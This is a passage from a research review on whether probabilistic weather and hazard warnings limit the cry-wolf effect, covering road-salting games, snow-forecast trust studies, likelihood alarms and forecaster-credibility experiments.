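The other experiments in the thesis gave mixed results on whether probabilities raise trust. In the first salting experiment, which used a five-point scale, students who saw the chance of a freeze gave an average trust rating of 2.58, against 2.14 for those who saw only the temperature. In a later experiment, students who saw both the chance of a freeze and a recommendation gave 2.47, against 2.43 for the comparison group. Students in the same experiment who read the chance as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this") gave 2.77, significantly higher than the comparison group's rating.

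LeClerc also surveyed readers of a weather blog about climate change and analysed 784 replies. Half of the readers saw a single projection, such as a rise of 3°F in average temperature. The others also read that there was a 90% chance of a rise between 2°F and 4°F. On a six-point scale, the range raised trust from 3.62 to 3.82 for temperature and from 3.52 to 3.77 for sea level. Nobody in this study saw a projection fail, so the range can't have raised trust by softening people's reaction to failure. People may find a forecast with a range more complete or more honest.

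He tested that idea more directly with a game about drought in which only some players learned after each decision whether the drought had come. He had expected probabilities to help mainly by making a failed forecast look less wrong, which would require players to see the failures. But players given probabilities made better decisions whether or not they saw the outcomes, and they didn't trust the projections more in either case. He thought this surprising enough to need replication. For now, it suggests that probabilities help mostly because they contain useful information, rather than by making failures more forgivable.

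The trust question asked how much students trusted the forecast to help them make their decision. A forecast with a probability is more useful for that, so a student could rate it higher without thinking the forecaster more competent or honest.

### When the forecasts became less accurate

*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing protection against the cry-wolf effect. It examines the effect of less accurate forecasts rather than the effect of false alarms, and the thesis describes its design in detail.

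The game had 120 nights and a fine of $6,000, so salting was worth the cost whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 17%. The forecasts were wrong by 3.3°F on average in one half of the game and by 6.5°F in the other. About half of the students began with the more accurate forecasts. One group saw the chance of a freeze as a percentage, another saw it as a frequency, a third saw a recommendation, and a fourth saw only the temperature.

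Among the 150 students who began with accurate forecasts, every group made worse decisions when the forecast errors grew. The table shows how much more each group's choices cost per night than the best possible choices.

| Students saw | Accurate forecasts | Inaccurate forecasts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | $264 |
| Temperature and frequency | $89 | $320 | $231 |
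| Temperature and recommendation | $127 | $459 | $332 |
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | $382 |

The percentage and the frequency therefore reduced the damage to decision quality, and the test for an interaction confirms this. It isn't clear that trust had anything to do with it. Both halves of the game used the same temperature forecasts, but a forecast of 34°F with a wide margin of error implies a greater chance of a freeze than the same forecast with a narrow one. The average chance rose from 25% in the accurate half to 36% in the inaccurate half, where salting became the right choice every night. Students who saw only the temperature had no direct way of knowing this.

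On a matched set of nights when salting was the right choice in both halves, students who saw a percentage or frequency salted 64% of the time with accurate forecasts and 72% with inaccurate ones. Among the other students, the rate fell from 63% to 58%. The students with probabilities may have done better because they could see that the risk had risen, which would have helped them even if they had lost as much trust as the others. The recommendation was also to salt on all these nights, but most students had stopped paying attention to it.

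Trust fell in all four groups when the forecasts became less accurate. It was higher overall among students who saw a percentage or frequency, but the test for an interaction was not significant, so there is no good evidence that their trust fell by less. LeClerc writes that uncertainty estimates act "as a sort of insulation against distrust", but his data support only a higher overall level of trust, and protection against less accurate forecasts only for the students' decisions.

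The benefit disappeared among the 134 students who began with the inaccurate forecasts. Those given probabilities made no better decisions than the others in either half of the game and trusted the forecasts no more. Trust in the accurate forecasts averaged 2.36 out of 5 when they came second, compared with 2.86 when they came first. LeClerc concludes that lost trust could not be regained, which is slightly too strong. These students had rated their trust in the inaccurate forecasts at only 2.02, so they regained some trust but not all of it.

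In this experiment, stating probabilities did not help a source that began badly. This matters for a new warning service, which may make its worst errors at the start. Many students had run out of virtual money by the last month, so LeClerc left the second and fourth months out of these comparisons. Fatigue and frustration may also have affected whichever half came second.

In a second experiment, he tested two explanations meant to make the recommendation work better without stating a probability. One group learned how the program calculated its threshold from the $1,000 cost and the $6,000 fine. Another read that the advice would pay off in the long run even if salting was unnecessary on some nights, and the text compared this to tossing a coin. Neither explanation improved the average cost or the trust ratings. This suggests that explaining why a good policy produces false alarms does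 not make people forgive them, at least when the explanation is a paragraph of instructions.

### Too little salt at low probabilities

Probabilities did make one kind of mistake more common. On nights with a 17% to 23% chance of freezing, when salting was narrowly the better choice, students who saw the percentage left the roads bare 65% of the time, compared with 51% for students who saw only the temperature. On nights just below the threshold for salting, those who saw the percentage salted needlessly only 10% of the time, compared with 30% for the others. Students who saw percentages were therefore less likely to salt against small risks, even when salting was the better choice.

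This seems to be because students set their own thresholds too high. When LeClerc asked how they had decided, those who gave a percentage threshold put it at about 31% on average, nearly twice the best value of 17%. Only two of the 226 students mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the fine. The case for leaving the decision to users assumes that they will weigh these costs.

In this game, skipping the salt at a 20% chance of freezing costs $1,200 on average, only $200 more than salting, so the same students could make more of these mistakes and still have the best results overall. The habit would do much more harm where the cost-loss ratio is far below 17%, as it often is when lives are at stake. Someone who waits for a 30% chance before leaving home ahead of a deadly flood could ignore every warning, because the forecaster may never be able to give a probability that high.

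One remedy is to publish the probability and the recommendation together. In a third experiment, students who saw both made better decisions than students who saw only the temperature. On nights just above the threshold, however, those who saw both left the roads unsalted 60% of the time, against 55% for the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. LeClerc regards the combination as the best of the formats he tried. In an earlier summary of the series, *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2011) concluded that adding recommendations did not improve performance beyond what the uncertainty estimates had achieved alone. No experiment in the series directly compared the combination with the probability alone, so it is unclear whether adding the recommendation helps.

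### A rare and extreme night

Students under-reacted much more in an experiment about a rare event. They again salted the roads against ordinary frost for $1,000, with a $6,000 fine for a mistake. They could also spend $2,000 on a special salt that protected the roads at 0°F or below, and were fined $12,000 if it got that cold and they had not used it. The temperature plunged over several nights late in the first month, and on one of those nights the chance of such extreme cold was 10%, 17%, 24% or 31%, depending on the group.

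One set of students saw only the temperature forecast, which was between 2°F and 6°F that night. A second set also saw the probability of extreme cold, and a third saw an odds ratio instead of the probability. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the ratio compares that night's odds with those of a typical winter night. Where the second set saw a 24% chance of extreme cold, the third saw odds "9.5 times greater" than usual. The table shows the share of students who bought the special salt, among 286 in all.

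| Chance of 0°F or below | Temperature only | With probability | With odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | 83% | 29% | 91% |

When the chance was 24%, 18% of the students who saw the probability protected themselves, compared with 74% of those who saw only a forecast of 3°F. Adding an accurate number made the response far worse, because 3°F looks very close to zero but a 24% chance makes the event sound unlikely. The size of the probability also had little effect on how many people acted, since almost the same share bought special salt at 10% as at 24%.

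LeClerc concluded that odds ratios are good for rare and dangerous events but also cause overreaction, because 41% of the students who saw one bought special salt at a 10% chance of extreme cold. He put the break-even point at 17% by dividing the $2,000 price of special salt by the $12,000 fine, which compares special salt with no salt at all. But on a night with a forecast of 6°F, an ordinary freeze was practically certain, so the real alternative was ordinary salt at $1,000. Special salt cost $1,000 more and removed the risk of the fine, so it was worth buying whenever the chance of extreme cold was above about 8%. At 10%, ordinary salt cost $2,200 on average, including fines, and special salt cost $2,000.

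At the game's prices, then, special salt was the better choice at all four levels. The students who bought it at 10% were right by a narrow margin, and the experiment gives no clear case of the odds ratio leading people to overspend on the rare event. The probability format also seems to have failed more badly than he reported, since more than 70% of the students who saw a probability made the wrong choice at every level.

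The evidence is limited because each student faced only one such night and each figure in the table comes from about 24 students. Odds ratios also didn't help on ordinary nights, when most of them indicated only that the chance of frost was no greater than usual. On those nights, the students given probabilities made the best decisions and gave the highest trust ratings.

Under-reaction on this scale would also make a cry-wolf effect hard to detect, because the students who saw probabilities had little response to lose.

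### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

The players in all the salting experiments were first-year psychology students, aged about 19 on average, who earned course credit and could win up to about $10. University students are probably more comfortable with percentages than most of the public. *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (Grounds, 2016), a later thesis from the same department, was motivated by the concern that some users may benefit less than others. A press release, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (PR Newswire, 2015), announced that the public is more likely to trust and comply with bad weather warnings that state a probability, although the study included no sample of the public.

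The small stakes could bias the results either way. Students with a few dollars to gain may gamble more readily than a town's road manager would. They may be more forgiving of false alarms, since wasting $1,000 of virtual money doesn't close a business or send a family to a shelter. LeClerc acknowledges that rewards under $10 may not represent the weight of real decisions, and that road managers consider many other things, including whether it will rain or snow.

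The rules for payment and exclusion also differed between the false-alarm groups. Students received money for matching the balance that perfect obedience to their own program would have produced, which was $15,000 for the 20% threshold and $0 for the 40% threshold. A student who salted every night finished with $10,000, enough to earn a prize at the two higher thresholds but not at the two lower ones. LeClerc removed students who did this, reasoning that they were playing for the guaranteed prize. That was reasonable, but the incentives still changed along with the false alarms. This difference doesn't affect the comparisons between students with and without probabilities at the same threshold, which is another reason to have more confidence in them.

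The experiments covered only a narrow range of false alarms, which is their most serious limitation as evidence on whether probabilities protect against the cry-wolf effect. Even the most accurate program was wrong in more than half of its recommendations, and no group's average monthly trust reached 3.5, the middle of the scale. The students didn't much trust their source, whereas a cry-wolf effect is mostly a loss of trust that people once had. A better test would begin with a source whose alerts usually come true, then increase the false alarms while keeping the number of misses fixed. It would also need a group that received a plain alert, with no temperature to soften it, and several hundred people in each group.

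## Other experiments with repeated warnings and feedback

Some players in Bolton and Katok's laboratory game received far more reliable forecasts than the students in the road-salting experiment did. The game also provided the most direct evidence so far on whether stating a probability reduces the damage done by each wrong forecast.

### Forecasts that go against the default

Bolton and Katok told their 240 players that the chance of losing 100 tokens in a round would average 50% over 100 rounds. Without other information, a player's default choice is therefore to always buy protection when it costs 25 tokens and never buy it when it costs 75.

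Three-quarters of the players also received a forecast every round. Some saw the chance of a loss in that round, some saw advice to take the cost or the risk, and some saw both. The advice was always to make the choice that paid better on average. Players were told this, and that the advice would sometimes turn out wrong. Each combination of price and forecast had 30 students. The table shows how often they made the choice with the better expected payoff.

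| Forecast | Price of protection | No forecast | Probability | Advice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the default | 25 | 70% | 78% | 87% | 83% |
| Agrees with the default | 75 | 77% | 81% | 86% | 83% |
| Goes against the default | 25 | 28% | 94% | 68% | 91% |
| Goes against the default | 75 | 22% | 88% | 62% | 82% |

Probabilities did much better than advice when the forecast went against the default, and advice did somewhat better when the forecast agreed with the default. Players who saw both probabilities and advice came within six percentage points of the better format in every row.

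The implication for warnings depends on the price of protection. At 75 tokens, the default is to take the risk, so a forecast against the default is a warning, and players heeded it far more often when it came as a probability. At 25 tokens, the default is to buy protection, so a forecast against the default is an all-clear and a warning agrees with the default. Players heeded those warnings 78% of the time when they saw a probability and 87% when they saw advice. Players who saw probabilities probably went without protection at chances such as 30% or 40%, much as the salting students left roads bare at 20%. Many public warnings resemble the 25-token case, because leaving a flood plain is a small burden compared with drowning, and in that case an instruction works better.

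If the chances of loss ranged evenly from 0 to 100%, as the researchers' benchmark figures imply, about one forecast in four went against the default. Weighting the results accordingly gives 80% to 85% good choices over the whole game for every type of forecast. But the mistakes were not equally costly. When protection cost 75 tokens, a player who made every choice correctly would have taken risks averaging 37.5%. On average, players who saw a probability took smaller risks than that, and players who saw only advice took larger ones.

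### The damage from each wrong forecast

Bolton and Katok then counted how many forecasts had already turned out wrong for each player. They tested whether a higher count made the player less likely to follow a forecast that went against the default. Leaving out two small terms that they could not distinguish from zero, their estimate is

log odds of following = 1.90 + 0.0248 × t − 0.0700 × W − 0.0401 × R × W

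Here t is the round number and W is the number of wrong forecasts so far. R is 1 for players who saw only advice and 0 for players who saw a probability, with or without advice.

Each wrong forecast multiplies the odds of following the next one by about 0.93 for players who saw a probability and by about 0.90 for players who saw only advice. After ten wrong forecasts, the factors are about 0.50 and 0.33. With other terms held fixed, a player who would otherwise follow such forecasts 90% of the time would follow them 82% of the time after ten errors if shown probabilities, and 75% of the time if shown only advice. (Including an omitted term that also depends on W changes the factors after ten errors to 0.58 and 0.39.) Taken at face value, these estimates show that probabilities gave only partial protection, since players who saw them also lost confidence with every error.

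Players were also learning the game. The positive term for t means that they followed good forecasts more often in later rounds. Ten errors took about 32 rounds to accumulate, and in that time learning multiplies the odds of following a good forecast by 2.2. This is enough to cancel the damage from the errors for players who saw probabilities, but the odds for players who saw only advice still end up about a quarter lower. The cry-wolf effect in this game is therefore a difference between players who had seen more errors and players who had seen fewer by the same stage. The computer drew the outcomes separately for each player, so luck determined who saw more errors, which is a strength of the design.

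The researchers repeated the experiment with 118 students at another university, using only the higher price of protection. Everyone received advice. Half also saw the probability, and half of each group read an explanation of how the advice followed from the price, the loss and the chance of losing. After ten errors, the odds of following a forecast that went against the default fell to about 0.39 of their starting value with advice alone, 0.57 with the explanation, 0.71 with the probability and 0.58 with both. The explanation therefore added nothing to the benefit of the probability and may have reduced it. Nor did the explanation significantly improve players' choices, and LeClerc had found the same with the explanations he gave students deciding whether to salt roads.

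One weakness of these estimates is that the researchers counted misses as "false alarms". Assuming again that the chances were evenly spread, about 31 forecasts in 100 were wrong at either price. When protection cost 75 tokens, about 28 of those 31 errors were misses and only three were false alarms. The source issued about 25 warnings in 100 rounds, and roughly seven in eight came true. When protection cost 25 tokens, about 28 of the errors were false alarms, but players stopped following the all-clears, not the warnings. Both versions therefore measure a general loss of confidence in a source that makes mistakes, and neither isolates the classic case, in which people ignore a warning because earlier warnings were false.

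The other weakness is that the published model assumes people given probabilities and people given advice were equally ready to follow a forecast against the default before any errors had occurred. The table shows a large average gap between the two groups, and some of it may have existed from the first rounds. The model can fit an early gap only by estimating that each error did more damage to advice. By a rough calculation, a constant gap as large as the one in the table could produce the whole estimated difference per error. Bolton and Katok added controls for the type of forecast, and in their fullest version the extra damage to advice shrank from 0.0401 to 0.0249 per error but remained statistically significant. Those controls also cover forecasts that agree with the default, so they do not remove the problem. Probabilities may have slowed the loss of confidence, or they may have been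 more persuasive from the beginning.

### Trust after a bad snow forecast

*The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023) reports an experiment on snow forecasts that tested trust directly and let the size of the errors vary. In it, 398 psychology students advised schools on whether to close. Each student made 130 decisions. For each one, they read a Monday forecast and a Tuesday forecast of Wednesday's snowfall. They were to advise closing if they expected six inches or more. The forecasts and outcomes came, with small changes, from records of a real storm in the eastern United States in February 2017.

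Students lost two points for closing a school and six for keeping it open on a day with six inches of snow or more, so the cost-loss ratio was one-third. Half of the students saw only the expected snow depth. The others also saw the chance of six inches or more, which the researchers had adjusted where necessary to match how often that much snow fell. After learning the outcome, students used a six-point scale to rate how much they had trusted the forecasts to help them decide.

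Average trust was 3.99 with the probability and 3.82 without it, a difference of about an eighth of the typical spread in the ratings. Each additional inch of error raised the odds of a lower trust rating by 17% among students who saw only the depth and by 13% among those who also saw the probability. A five-inch error therefore multiplied the odds by 2.2 without the probability and by 1.8 with it.

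This is a protective effect on trust, which Joslyn and LeClerc had looked for in the road-salting game and not found. It is small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). It also concerns a student's reaction to the error on the screen. The ratings were not designed to show whether a bad forecast in one week reduced trust in the next, and the instructions assigned each week to a different school district so that students would treat the weeks as separate. Fewer than a fifth of the wrong forecasts were on the other side of the six-inch line from the outcome. Most errors were therefore cases such as a forecast of nine inches followed by seven, where the advice to close was still right, rather than false alarms or misses.

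The probability also helped students tell dangerous days from safe ones. When the chance of heavy snow was above one-third, the odds of closing were 44 times as high as on other days among students who saw the probability, and 23 times as high among those who did not. The average benefit was small. Choices fell short of the best choice by 1.43 points among students who saw the probability and by 1.47 among the others. Most mistakes in both groups were leaving schools open that should have closed.

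### Changing a forecast before the event

Forecasters can avoid a false alarm by withdrawing a warning when the danger recedes, but they may fear looking unreliable. *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) describes a case from western Washington State in October 2016. On a Wednesday, forecasters warned of historic and destructive winds for Saturday. By late Friday it was clear that the chance of an extreme storm was falling, but they did not immediately tell the public. Saturday was windy but not extreme, and local and national critics called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

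The researchers tested whether consistency is worth a loss of accuracy. In a shorter version of the school game, 363 students made 24 decisions using forecasts from four invented companies. Two companies always repeated Monday's forecast on Tuesday and two always changed it. Trust averaged 3.21 for the companies that repeated their forecasts and 3.07 for those that changed them. It averaged 3.35 when Tuesday's forecast was exactly right and 2.93 when it was two inches out, a difference three times as large.

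The comparison is slightly biased towards finding that errors damage trust more than revisions do, because every two-inch error fell on the wrong side of the closing threshold and the revisions were somewhat smaller, at 1.5 inches on average. But the 2023 experiment used more realistic revisions of up to eight inches, and trust even rose slightly with the size of the revision. Each additional inch lowered the odds of a poor rating by 10% among students who saw the probability and by 4% among those who did not.

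Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that students took a revision as a sign that the forecast was uncertain, so they were less disappointed when it was wrong. Students did expect a wider range of snowfall after a larger revision. They also understood which forecast to use, since Tuesday's figure influenced their own estimates about ten times as strongly as Monday's. Students may instead have judged the source more favorably because its revisions pointed in the right direction. The forecast went up in 61% of the revised pairs, and in 72% of those cases even more snow fell than the second forecast had predicted. The experiments included fewer cases resembling a warning that a forecaster scales down and finally cancels.

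Even so, the results weaken one argument for keeping a binary alert in place. If a revision reduces trust less than an error does, a forecaster should usually withdraw a warning once the danger has passed. A probability makes this easier, because she can lower it from 60% to 30% and then to 10% without having to announce that she was wrong.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The benefit of a stated probability seems to depend on its accuracy. In their 2020 experiment, Burgeno and Joslyn also gave half of the students the chance of six inches or more of snow. The stated chances were 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, but heavy snow fell half the time whichever chance was stated. Students who saw these figures trusted the forecasts no more than the others did, and their trust fell just as much when the forecasts were wrong.

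The researchers suspected that the unreliable probabilities were to blame, so they calibrated the forecasts carefully in 2023. Their explanation is plausible, because the probabilities could not help anyone tell a dangerous day from a safe one, and a student who left schools open at a stated 30% was making an expensive mistake when the real chance was 50%. But the two experiments also differed in the number of decisions and the range of snowfall, and no experiment in this series compared accurate with inaccurate probabilities. Students who saw only a few forecasts at each probability level could hardly have noticed the error, so it is more likely that they gained nothing from the numbers than that they recognized them as wrong.

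A larger experiment, *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024), tested what happens when a source overstates its probabilities for some time. In it, 2,000 people in the United Kingdom played ten "seasons" online, and in each season an extreme climate could wipe out their 500 points. They saw a forecast with the chance of an extreme season, and the word "warning" if it was 60% or more, then named the most they would pay for full protection. The computer would later draw the price at random, so they had no reason to misstate this amount.

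One group received accurate forecasts. A second group received too many warnings, because the program replaced true chances of 15% to 40% with stated chances of 60% to 85%. In the first nine seasons, 58% of this group's warnings were false alarms, compared with 25% in the accurate group. A third group received too few warnings. The tenth forecast was accurate for everyone, so the groups' responses to it could be compared directly.

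| Earlier forecasts | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Too many warnings | 305 | 170 |
| Too few warnings | 349 | 202 |

People who had seen many false alarms offered 25 points less after a warning. This is a small effect, a fifth of the typical spread between people, but it lasted. False alarms in the first three seasons reduced the final offer about as much as those in the last three. These people's offers still rose with the stated probability as steeply as in the accurate group, and the difference between a low and a high probability affected offers much more than the history of false alarms.

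So stating a probability does not remove the cry-wolf effect. Removing it would not have been good here, because the source was exaggerating the risk. After a warning in the second group, the stated chance of an extreme season averaged about 70%, but the true chance was about 44%. Protection was worth about 135 points less than the forecast implied, but people lowered their valuation of it by only 25 points.

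Nine seasons gave participants little evidence about whether the forecasts were exaggerated. A typical participant saw seven or eight warnings, about four of them false, and that record is only about three times as likely from an exaggerating source as from an accurate one. Someone who began 90% sure that the forecasts were accurate should have reduced the offer by about 35 points. The actual reduction was close to that, so participants lost about as much trust as they should have if they began with a good opinion of the source.

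Hembach-Stunden and colleagues conclude that including probabilities may matter more than the long-run rate of false and missed alarms. Their experiment can't establish this, because no group got a plain warning without a probability. It does show that people can respond less to a source's warnings while still distinguishing a 60% warning from an 85% one. People who have lost trust in a binary alert can't do this, because it doesn't distinguish levels of risk.

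The researchers had not expected the third group's reaction. Missed events made people offer more even when there was a warning, and their offers followed the stated probability less closely. They had learned that the source understated the danger, and they seem to have adjusted all its probabilities upwards. A low-probability warning from such a source could lead people to overspend on protection.

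### Choosing an alarm and living with it

How well people understand the trade-off between false alarms and misses affects which warning systems they will accept. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, measured this understanding by asking 207 people at the University of Arkansas how much they would pay for a warning of known quality.

Participants could lose $20 if the computer drew a black ball, and could protect themselves for $5. They knew the chance of a black ball and could buy a hint from one of a group of cartoon gremlins. Some gremlins always told the truth, some always said "black", and some always said "white". Participants knew how many of each kind there were, but not which one would give the hint. More "black" gremlins meant more false alarms, and more "white" gremlins meant more misses.

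A hint is worth as much as it lowers the average cost. If black balls turn up 10% of the time, the best choice without a hint is to go unprotected, which costs $2 on average. Suppose the hint is wrong for 10% of white balls and 10% of black ones. A person who follows it pays $5 for protection on 18% of occasions and loses $20 on 1%, for an average cost of $1.10, so the hint is worth 90 cents.

Doubling the hint's false-alarm rate, so that it wrongly labels 20% of the white balls black, lowers its value by 45 cents. Doubling its miss rate, so that it wrongly labels 20% of the black balls white, lowers its value by only 15 cents. False alarms matter more here because nine balls in ten are white, and each white ball can produce a false alarm. When black balls turn up 30% of the time, misses matter more.

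Participants did not adjust their offers for signals enough to reflect how common the danger was. When it was rare, they gave too little weight to false alarms, and when it was common, they gave too little weight to misses. They overpaid for poor signals and underpaid for good ones. Neither attitudes to risk nor weak skills in updating probabilities fully explained the pattern. Ugarov and colleagues think people mostly treat the two kinds of error alike.

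This suggests that people who choose a warning system for a rare danger may accept one with more false alarms than they should, and discover the drawbacks when they use it. In *Check or reject?*, von der Linde, Göcke and colleagues (2025) had people use a fire-warning app on their phones for two weeks. In the first of two field experiments, with 265 app users, false alarms significantly lowered trust in the app, motivation and the intention to go on using it. In the second, with 58 users, a fire-safety training course beforehand improved motivation, while game-like features had no effect. People received real alerts in their everyday lives, and two weeks was long enough for the damage to appear. The experiments do not show whether stating a probability would have reduced that damage.

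The two findings also bear on how to describe a warning's reliability. The Arkansas participants were bad at working out from error rates how much to trust an alert. A forecaster can spare people that calculation by giving the chance that the event will follow this particular warning, which already accounts for both error rates and the rarity of the event.

### Alarms that display a likelihood

Pilots, control-room staff and nurses face the cry-wolf problem many times a shift. Most alarm designers set a low threshold so that the alarm misses very little, which produces many false alarms. Before the 2010 blowout on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which killed 11 workers, someone had switched off the general safety alarm. According to a press report quoted by Ugarov and colleagues, this was to avoid having "people woke up at 3 a.m. from false alarms".

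Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, describe two ways operators respond when they lose trust in an on-or-off alarm. Some ignore it, which is dangerous. Others check every alarm against whatever information they have, which is safe but takes time away from their other work.

A likelihood alarm is an attempt to avoid both. It gives one of two or more levels of alert, depending on how strong the evidence of a problem is. Suppose a binary alarm sounds 100 times and 40 of the alarms are genuine. A designer might divide them into 30 "problem likely" alerts, of which 27 are genuine, and 70 "problem possible" alerts, of which 13 are genuine. The sensor is no better than before and there are still 60 false alarms, but 57 of them now come with the weaker message. An operator who stops other work for a "likely" alert will be right nine times in ten.

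In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested a display in which a simulated monitoring system told volunteers how likely a signal was. The volunteers had to perform a tracking task while watching four numbers on a screen and deciding whether they indicated a signal. The researchers concluded that such displays can improve how people divide their attention between tasks, and that people can combine the stated likelihood with their own reading of the data. The likelihood information did not necessarily add to the volunteers' mental load, which answers a common objection to including uncertainty in an alarm.

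Later work has mostly used alarms with three levels. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk report in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that these can reduce the performance problems of binary alarms, because the extra information guides operators' behaviour and makes their decisions more accurate. Operators can also do well with a binary alarm if they have a quick way to check it. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey studied the two remedies together and examined how performance depends on the mix of alert levels and the cost of checking.

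However, the salting experiments suggest that an operator who learns that "possible" alerts are usually false may stop responding to them. In the invented example, that would mean missing 13 of the 40 genuine problems. Researchers have worried since the 1980s that likelihood displays could make pilots less responsive for this reason. Where a miss could crash an aircraft, a designer may want the weaker alert to include an instruction, such as to check one instrument.

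Dividing attention better is also different from losing trust more slowly. After a run of errors, an operator might trust a three-level alarm no more than a binary one and still perform better with it, because he knows which alerts to take seriously. Unlike most people who receive public warnings, he may also see hundreds of alerts a month and learn from the results what each level means.

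## Experiments on a forecaster's credibility after one surprising outcome

While a nurse may hear hundreds of alarms a month, most people must judge a volcanologist on one forecast and one outcome. Several psychologists have studied this second situation by having participants read a short story in which an expert gives the chance of some event, rate the expert, learn what happened, and rate the expert again. The researchers vary only the wording of the forecast, so any difference in how far the ratings fall must come from the wording.

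The design measures credibility before and after one error for each wording, so it can distinguish a wording that protects credibility from one that is trusted more overall. Many of the salting comparisons could not. However, the error in the main experiments is the reverse of a false alarm.

### After an "unlikely" event occurs

Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, analysed the answers of 780 people in three online experiments. In the first, 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast about an erupting volcano. One group read that the lava was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 km, and another read that there was a "20% likelihood" that it would. Two other groups read both expressions, one with the word first and one with the number first. The lava then went further than 3.5 km.

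Participants rated, on five-point scales, how knowledgeable the expert seemed and how much they trusted the expert to give complete and unbiased information. The researchers averaged the two ratings into a credibility score.

Credibility fell in every group, least for the expert who said "20% likelihood" and most for the one who said "unlikely". The wording accounted for about 8% of the variation in the size of the drop, and for 22% of the variation in how correct people thought the forecast had been. Both results replicated in a further sample of 300 people. Before the outcome, the wording had no consistent effect on credibility in any of the three experiments, so the number reduced the loss of credibility without making the expert more trusted to begin with.

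The expert who said "unlikely (20% likelihood)" lost significantly more credibility than the one who gave only the number. People judged the forecast more correct when they read the number first, as in "20% likelihood (unlikely)", than when they read only the word.

In the second experiment, 243 people read about a flood or a forest fire. A range of 10–30% protected the expert's credibility as well as a plain 20% did, and both did better than "unlikely". In the third, with 246 people, a narrower range of 15–25% made no significant difference either. The researchers had expected ranges to do better, partly because of an earlier study of terrorism forecasts by Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic. In that study, after a wrong forecast, people blamed the forecaster less and found them more credible if they had given a range rather than a single percentage. For natural hazards, at least, forecasters can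 apparently admit that a probability is imprecise without losing or gaining much credibility.

Everyone in the third experiment saw a numerical forecast, but the less numerate participants still lowered their credibility ratings by 1.07 points after the forest fire and 0.62 after the flood. They also rated the forecast as less correct than the more numerate participants did (2.82 against 3.22 out of five). The researchers warn against making much of the difference because most of the sample was good with numbers. Still, it suggests that experiments on online volunteers may overstate how well a percentage would protect a forecaster's credibility with the general public.

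What people said they would do hardly depended on the wording. In the volcano story, participants rated whether to evacuate the capital city, 3 km from the crater, on a scale from 1 ("definitely should evacuate today") to 5 (definitely not). They then imagined that two years had passed and the same volcanologist had made the same forecast again. The average answer moved towards evacuation, from 2.67 to 2.06. In the other two experiments, people offered more for home insurance after the disaster than before it, and the wording again had no overall effect.

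These people trusted the expert less and took more precautions, which is sensible if they had learned that the expert understated the danger. Many explained that it was "better to be safe than sorry", and choosing to evacuate in a story has no consequences for the reader. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues saw a similar reaction with real money at stake, where people who had experienced missed events paid more for protection. After a false alarm, however, lower trust should make people less careful, so a wording that limits the damage from a miss might do nothing to reduce the cry-wolf effect.

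### When a likely event does not occur

In these stories, the equivalent of a false alarm is a "likely" event that fails to happen. The same three researchers had included this case in a 2017 conference paper, *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*. Giving the probability as a number preserved the forecaster's credibility after an unlikely event occurred, but not after a likely event failed to occur.

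Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, then tested every combination of forecast and outcome in two experiments, with 258 and 601 people. Participants imagined consulting a financial adviser about a company's stock. The adviser said it was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially over the next year, or had about a 20% or 70% chance of doing so (25% or 75% in the second experiment). Participants imagined following the forecast, buying the stock if the chance was high and not buying it if the chance was low. After learning whether they were richer or poorer as a result, they rated the forecast's accuracy, their trust in the adviser, and how much credit or blame the adviser deserved. The researchers combined the three ratings into one credibility score.

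The table shows which wording earned the higher score. The differences are in units of the typical spread between people.

| Forecast | Outcome | Closest case for a warning | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low chance | Event occurs | Miss | Number ahead by 0.96 | Number ahead by 0.80 |
| Low chance | Event does not occur | Correct negative | Word ahead by 0.80 | Word ahead by 0.46 |
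| High chance | Event occurs | Hit | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| High chance | Event does not occur | False alarm | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The bottom row matters most for the cry-wolf effect. An investor who lost money on a stock given a 70% chance of rising resembles a road manager who salted the roads and saw no ice, although the adviser predicted a gain and a forecaster warns of harm. Saying "70%" instead of "likely" did not help the adviser. Each group in the larger experiment had about 75 people, too few to reliably detect an advantage smaller than about half a standard deviation, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

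The second row complicates the recommendation of Jenkins and colleagues that scientists should use numbers for unlikely events wherever possible. If a forecaster's 20% is calibrated, the event does not happen four times in five, and each time the forecaster who said "unlikely" is rated higher. Weighting the results of the first experiment by how often each outcome would occur gives "unlikely" an average lead of about 0.45. In the second experiment, where the number was 25%, the lead would be about 0.15. This is rough arithmetic on ratings of a single forecast. It also treats all outcomes as equally important to the forecaster's reputation, although a flood that experts called unlikely probably does more damage than four weeks without a flood can repair. Even so, the advantage of numbers in the volcano story depends on the researchers having chosen the outcome in which the event happens, which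 would occur only one time in five.

### Directionality

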